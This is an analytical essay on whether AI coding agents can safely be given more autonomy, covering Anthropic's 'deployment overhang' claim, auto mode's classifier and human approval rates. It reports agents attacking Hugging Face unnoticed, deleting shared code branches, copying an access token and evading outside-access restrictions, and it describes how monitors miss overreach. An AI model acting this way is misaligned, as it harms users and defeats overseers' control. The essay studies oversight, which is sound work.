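Deployment exceeds capability when people give agents jobs they usually can't do, and it exceeds supervision when agents do more than the people responsible for them can notice and stop in time. The Hugging Face agents show that these are different problems. They couldn't complete their assigned tasks, but they were able to attack another company for days before anyone at OpenAI understood what was happening.

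Supervision can fail like this even if most people use far less autonomy than agents could handle. Suppose a log of ten million ordinary turns also contained 1,200 runs that each lasted several days. The long runs would make up only about one entry in 8,300, so the median would still be under a minute and the 99.9th percentile would barely change. Yet those runs might do more damage than all the ordinary turns combined.

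Faster agents are harder to supervise because the people checking their work don't speed up. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a 2026 case study of Rakuten, reports that the company's agents now run for hours unattended and resolve issues about ten times faster. It also reports that Rakuten's progress increasingly depends on human judgment, which adding more agents doesn't supply. The case study is a customer story on a vendor's website, so it isn't neutral evidence, but this dependence on human judgment is an unflattering detail for a vendor to include.

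We can't work out from these incidents how often agents exceed their permission. About 700 of the tens of thousands of agents in OpenAI's test joined the attack, or between 0.7% and 3.5%. But Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents using the message board during the attack joined in. Neither figure would apply to a customer's coding agent. When OpenAI reran the test with ChatGPT's instructions and harness, it found that agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. Public reports may also be incomplete, because companies can choose which successes to announce and can disclose only the incidents they have noticed.

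## The claim that agents could be given more autonomy

In February 2026, Anthropic's study of Claude Code reported a "significant deployment overhang", meaning that released models could handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had far too much freedom, but this does not necessarily contradict the finding, because a security test with the usual protections switched off is very different from ordinary use of a coding product. However, the evidence for the overhang also fits several other explanations.

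### From longer runs to unused autonomy

Anthropic doesn't set out its argument step by step, but it amounts to this:

1. The longest Claude Code turns nearly doubled in length between October 2025 and January 2026, and they grew smoothly across model releases.
2. Users with more experience let Claude act without approval more often.
3. Inside Anthropic, people intervened less while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.
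4. If the models' ability had been the limit, turns would have lengthened in jumps at each launch, and looser supervision would have made results worse.

Conclusion: released models can handle more autonomy than people give them.

The fourth premise is the weakest, because better models can produce smooth growth if people adopt them gradually. Suppose a new model can handle turns twice as long, and a tenth of heavy users switch to it each week. The longest turns would then lengthen over several weeks, with no jump on launch day. Anthropic also had few launches to examine, since its main releases in the period were Sonnet 4.5 near the start and Opus 4.5 in November. Jellyfish's logs did show a jump when Opus 4.7 came out.

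Anthropic itself mentions two other possible causes, a better product and more ambitious requests. If the product got better at summarising its history, for example, runs could continue for longer because the model and harness together could do more, not because people had been withholding autonomy before. More ambitious requests are better evidence of an overhang, but only if the agent completed them with a model that people already had, which turn lengths don't show.

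Run lengths may have declined after mid-January because the longest runs came from holiday hobby projects, as Anthropic suggests. If so, Claude worked longest when mistakes mattered least, and those runs are weak evidence of whether it could have handled paid work with the same freedom.

The premise about experienced users shows that they trust Claude more, but it doesn't show that their trust is justified. Some may just be tired of approving requests. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let Claude run certain commands without asking, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic reports that many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

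Better models could explain Anthropic's internal figures even if there were no overhang. Suppose Claude made six mistakes per session in August and people corrected 90% of them, or 5.4. If a better model made 3.7 mistakes per session in December and people still corrected 90% of them, they would correct 3.3. These correction rates match the ones Anthropic reported for the two months, but in this example autonomy grows only as fast as capability.

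### Unreliable agents, small requests and careless users

People may already give agents about as much autonomy as the agents' reliability on messy work warrants. The best evidence comes from OpenAI, whose researchers have strong models and ample computing power. In October, agents still finished only 35% of their four-to-eight-hour tasks without help, according to EconoTimes. Naam puts OpenAI's internal 80% horizon at about 12 minutes. An agent seven times as fast as a person would finish a 12-minute job in under two minutes, so a user who checks Claude Code after 45 seconds doesn't seem especially cautious.

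This comparison is rough because it combines data on two companies' agents and relies on a very uncertain horizon estimate. But other evidence also points to agents being unreliable. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a growing gap between agents' performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. When they had leading agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the results. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning quoted in Fortune (2026), argues that automating a task loses its value if the agent cuts corners to please the user.

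Unreliability is a poor explanation for short turns that end in success. Many of the requests in the usage logs were small, which probably explains much of the 45-second median. Request size explains less about the longest turns, or about people who split a large job into small requests because they don't trust the agent with all of it.

Some users already give agents too much autonomy. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions in June started with permission checks off. Agents make mistakes even when experts use them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes incidents inside the company in which Claude deleted shared branches of code after misreading an instruction, copied an engineer's access token to a computing cluster and tried to change the structure of a live database.

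Despite these cases, agents may still be able to handle more autonomy than they are given in typical use. If so, telling everyone to trust agents more could help in most cases but make the dangerous ones worse.

### Why people hold agents back

Default settings affect autonomy most directly, because many people never change them. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code in manual mode stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Other companies also restrict their agents. Anthropic estimated that 80% of the tool calls in its API sample came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions or required approval.

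People can change an agent's settings faster than they can learn to trust it. Suppose a manager will leave an agent alone only once she is 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 2% of jobs. Even if the agent never fails, she needs to see about 150 successes in a row. This takes 30 working days if the agent does five short jobs a day, but nearly three years if it does one long job a week, and several new models will have come out by then. People can therefore learn to trust agents with short jobs much sooner than with long ones, even if the agents are equally reliable at both.

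Someone also has to answer for an agent's mistakes. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, sets three separate conditions: the system must be technically capable, the law and the organisation's contracts and policies must permit its use, and an accountable person must accept the remaining risk. An agent might save a hospital ten minutes on each prescription, but the doctor who would be blamed for a wrong dose gets little of that benefit and may reasonably insist on checking every prescription.

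Healthcare seems to work this way. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026) reports that medical agents operate as tightly constrained assistants, even when vendors advertise them as capable of autonomous clinical reasoning. It points out that a system that scores 95% on autonomous diagnosis may never be allowed to diagnose alone. These limits could be an overhang caused by liability, or a sensible response to tests that leave out the hardest parts of medicine.

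Checking an agent's work can take longer than producing it. Suppose an agent works seven times as fast as a person, and a reviewer needs a quarter of the time the job would take by hand. Every hour of agent work then needs an hour and 45 minutes of review. One reviewer can't keep up with even one agent working continuously, so giving that agent more autonomy would mostly increase the amount of unreviewed work.

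Companies can reorganise around this. Anthropic reports that Nuro, a self-driving technology company, runs research agents overnight and has people review their finished changes in the morning. Kapoor and colleagues expect such changes in people and organisations to determine how fast AI affects society, more than improvements in the models do. That would produce an overhang almost automatically, because a new model can arrive in a day, before people have changed how they work. However, they offer this expectation as a thesis for a new research organisation to explore, and their doubts about open-ended work support the view that unreliability also limits autonomy.

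### How auto mode replaces approval prompts

Anthropic's auto mode removes most approval prompts but keeps some checks. As Anthropic described it in March, Claude can read files and edit code inside the project without further review. A second model reviews riskier actions, such as running commands or changing files outside the project. It sees the user's messages and Claude's actions but not Claude's explanations, so Claude can't persuade it to approve an action.

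The classifier first runs a quick yes-or-no check that is deliberately too strict, then reasons about any action the check flags. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff, this second stage cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. At that rate, about two of every 500 harmless actions would be blocked. When an action is blocked, Claude usually looks for another way to do it. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude asks a person.

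The classifier interrupted less often but missed more real problems. It let through 17% of 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what a user wanted, compared with 6.6% for the quick check alone. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed change doesn't authorise overwriting the project's shared history.

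Anthropic later compared auto mode with the 1,053 paid testers described earlier. In a separate experiment, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated day of agent activity. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The table shows the share of unwanted actions that each method blocked. Yan's percentages are calculated from the reported counts and the differences between groups.

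| Test | People approving each action | Automated review |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers, one dangerous command each | 13.6% | 89% |
| Yan's simulated day | About 60% | About 54% |
| Real unwanted actions inside Anthropic | | 83% |

People did far better in Yan's experiment than Anthropic's testers did, perhaps because more than a third of the actions in it were unwanted. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many routine ones, which is closer to real use of a good agent. If people pay less attention when problems are rare, human approval will work less well as agents improve.

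Among sessions from real use that its safety system had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't asked for in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. This is some of the best evidence that agents can safely work with fewer human approvals, but it doesn't show how often harm occurs across all sessions. Auto mode's apparent advantage would disappear if, for example, the system had flagged 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of 10,000 auto mode sessions. The same percentages would then mean about six harmful manual sessions and seven harmful auto mode ones.

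Anthropic also says that business customers who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. They chose to adopt it, so they may have been more productive already, and more changes aren't necessarily better ones. Even a fair comparison would test Claude together with the classifier, so it wouldn't show that Claude could handle the same freedom without review.

### What a high approval rate proves

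Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's March account and 97% according to its August one. These figures don't prove that people approve without reading, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were reasonable. They also don't prove that the agent is safe, because someone who approves everything also approves the dangerous requests.

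Supervision can also be useful even when users reject few requests. If a user rejects three of 100 prompts, and one of those three actions would have deleted a week's work, reviewing all 100 may have been worthwhile. Researchers can tell whether users are checking requests only if they know which requests were bad, so the planted command in Anthropic's study is much stronger evidence of inattention than the approval rate.

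Yan's experiment shows that giving people more control over the prompts may not solve the problem. One group set standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. This left most decisions for later, when they often said yes. They personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through in their group. The group blocked a smaller share of unwanted actions than either of the other groups.

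### More autonomy without a new model

An overhang matters because people could use it up quickly. Hall (2026) reported in *PSA* that auto mode became the default for Claude Code users on several of Anthropic's plans on 14 August 2026. Suppose a two-hour job used to produce a prompt every two minutes. If the classifier handles all of them, the time an agent can work without a person rises 60-fold, from two minutes to two hours. At METR's recent doubling times, a time horizon would take 17 to 25 months to grow that much.

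The actual change was probably smaller, because many users had already turned off prompts or written broad rules to avoid them. Unlike those users, people in auto mode still have a classifier checking their agent. For someone who had approved everything without looking, the new default could both increase autonomy and improve safety.

In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps as well, but the safety data it published cover only Claude Code. A programmer can often undo a bad edit, but someone using an agent for email may be unable to unsend a message. Testing a model at its release can't establish whether a later default is safe for a different kind of work. Companies should therefore test major changes to defaults before introducing them, much as they test new models.

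*The Agency Overhang*, a forum post, argues that models with superhuman knowledge but poor planning could go from relatively harmless to extremely dangerous soon after they learn to plan well. That change would require a new ability, whereas the overhang Anthropic describes requires only new permissions. In both cases, years of safe use under tight limits would be weak evidence about what would happen without those limits.

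Customers can give a released model more freedom by changing a setting, but they can't use a stronger internal model until the company releases it. If a company's internal model has a 40-hour horizon, its public model has a 20-hour horizon, and customers delegate jobs of up to five hours, the gap is eightfold for the internal model and fourfold for the public one. Only the fourfold gap reflects how customers use the model they have. The remaining factor of two comes from the company's decision not to release the stronger model.

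Internal models may also already work with a great deal of autonomy. OpenAI's long-running model got around restrictions on outside access while only a limited group could use it, and Anthropic's agents used an internal model to work on Fermat's Last Theorem for 11 days. Customer logs don't show how capable such models are or how much freedom staff give them.

### When to require approval

Anthropic advises governments not to require human approval of every agent action. It argues that such a requirement would create friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits", and that regulators should ask whether people can monitor an agent effectively and intervene when it matters. Anthropic sells agents and would gain from lighter rules, but the evidence on inattention supports it on this point. People who had to answer hundreds of prompts a day would probably approve them quickly.

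*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) accepts that frequent prompts wear people out, but argues for better human oversight rather than less. It applies Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that the more an automated system does, the less practice its operator gets and the less prepared they are to take over in an emergency. It recommends deliberate pauses at important points, rotating reviewers and training that keeps people's skills up. According to the paper, the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to monitor, intervene in and override high-risk systems. That requirement is closer to Anthropic's proposal than to a rule that someone must approve every step.

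However, monitoring works only if there is time to intervene. A developer who sees a bad edit can restore the old file, but if an agent sends a payment to the wrong account, noticing a minute later may be too late. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) points out that an action can also destroy what is needed to reverse it, as when an agent deletes a backup. These risks are a strong reason to require approval before irreversible actions, even if most other actions go ahead without it.

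*Preference Is Not Permission* (2026), a study of shopping agents, finds that people authorise much less when a sale is final, a price looks wrong or evidence about the product is missing. When users gave permissive instructions, several large models still held back in doubtful cases, but smaller ones almost never did. A general instruction to act freely is therefore a poor substitute for approval of a specific final purchase.

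Only 0.8% of the actions in Anthropic's API sample appeared irreversible, so requiring approval for those alone would mean about one prompt per 125 actions. Suppose one in 500 irreversible actions is a mistake that costs $50,000. The expected loss is then $100 per action, and a reviewer who catches 40% of the mistakes saves an average of $40 per review, for perhaps $5 of their time. If the mistake could be undone for $10, the same review would save less than a cent.

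Selective approval depends on identifying the right actions. According to *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, an agent may skip an approval step, or the step may be missing for the operation that most needs it. A company can reduce that risk by having the payment system or database require approval, instead of relying on the agent to ask for it. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems even in auto mode.

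Fewer prompts may not be enough to make people careful. Even early in their sessions, Anthropic's testers rejected only about 17% of the dangerous commands. A regulator that requires approval for irreversible actions should therefore also require companies to test their reviewers with planted mistakes and report how many the reviewers catch, since approval records alone would not show that the reviewers were careful.
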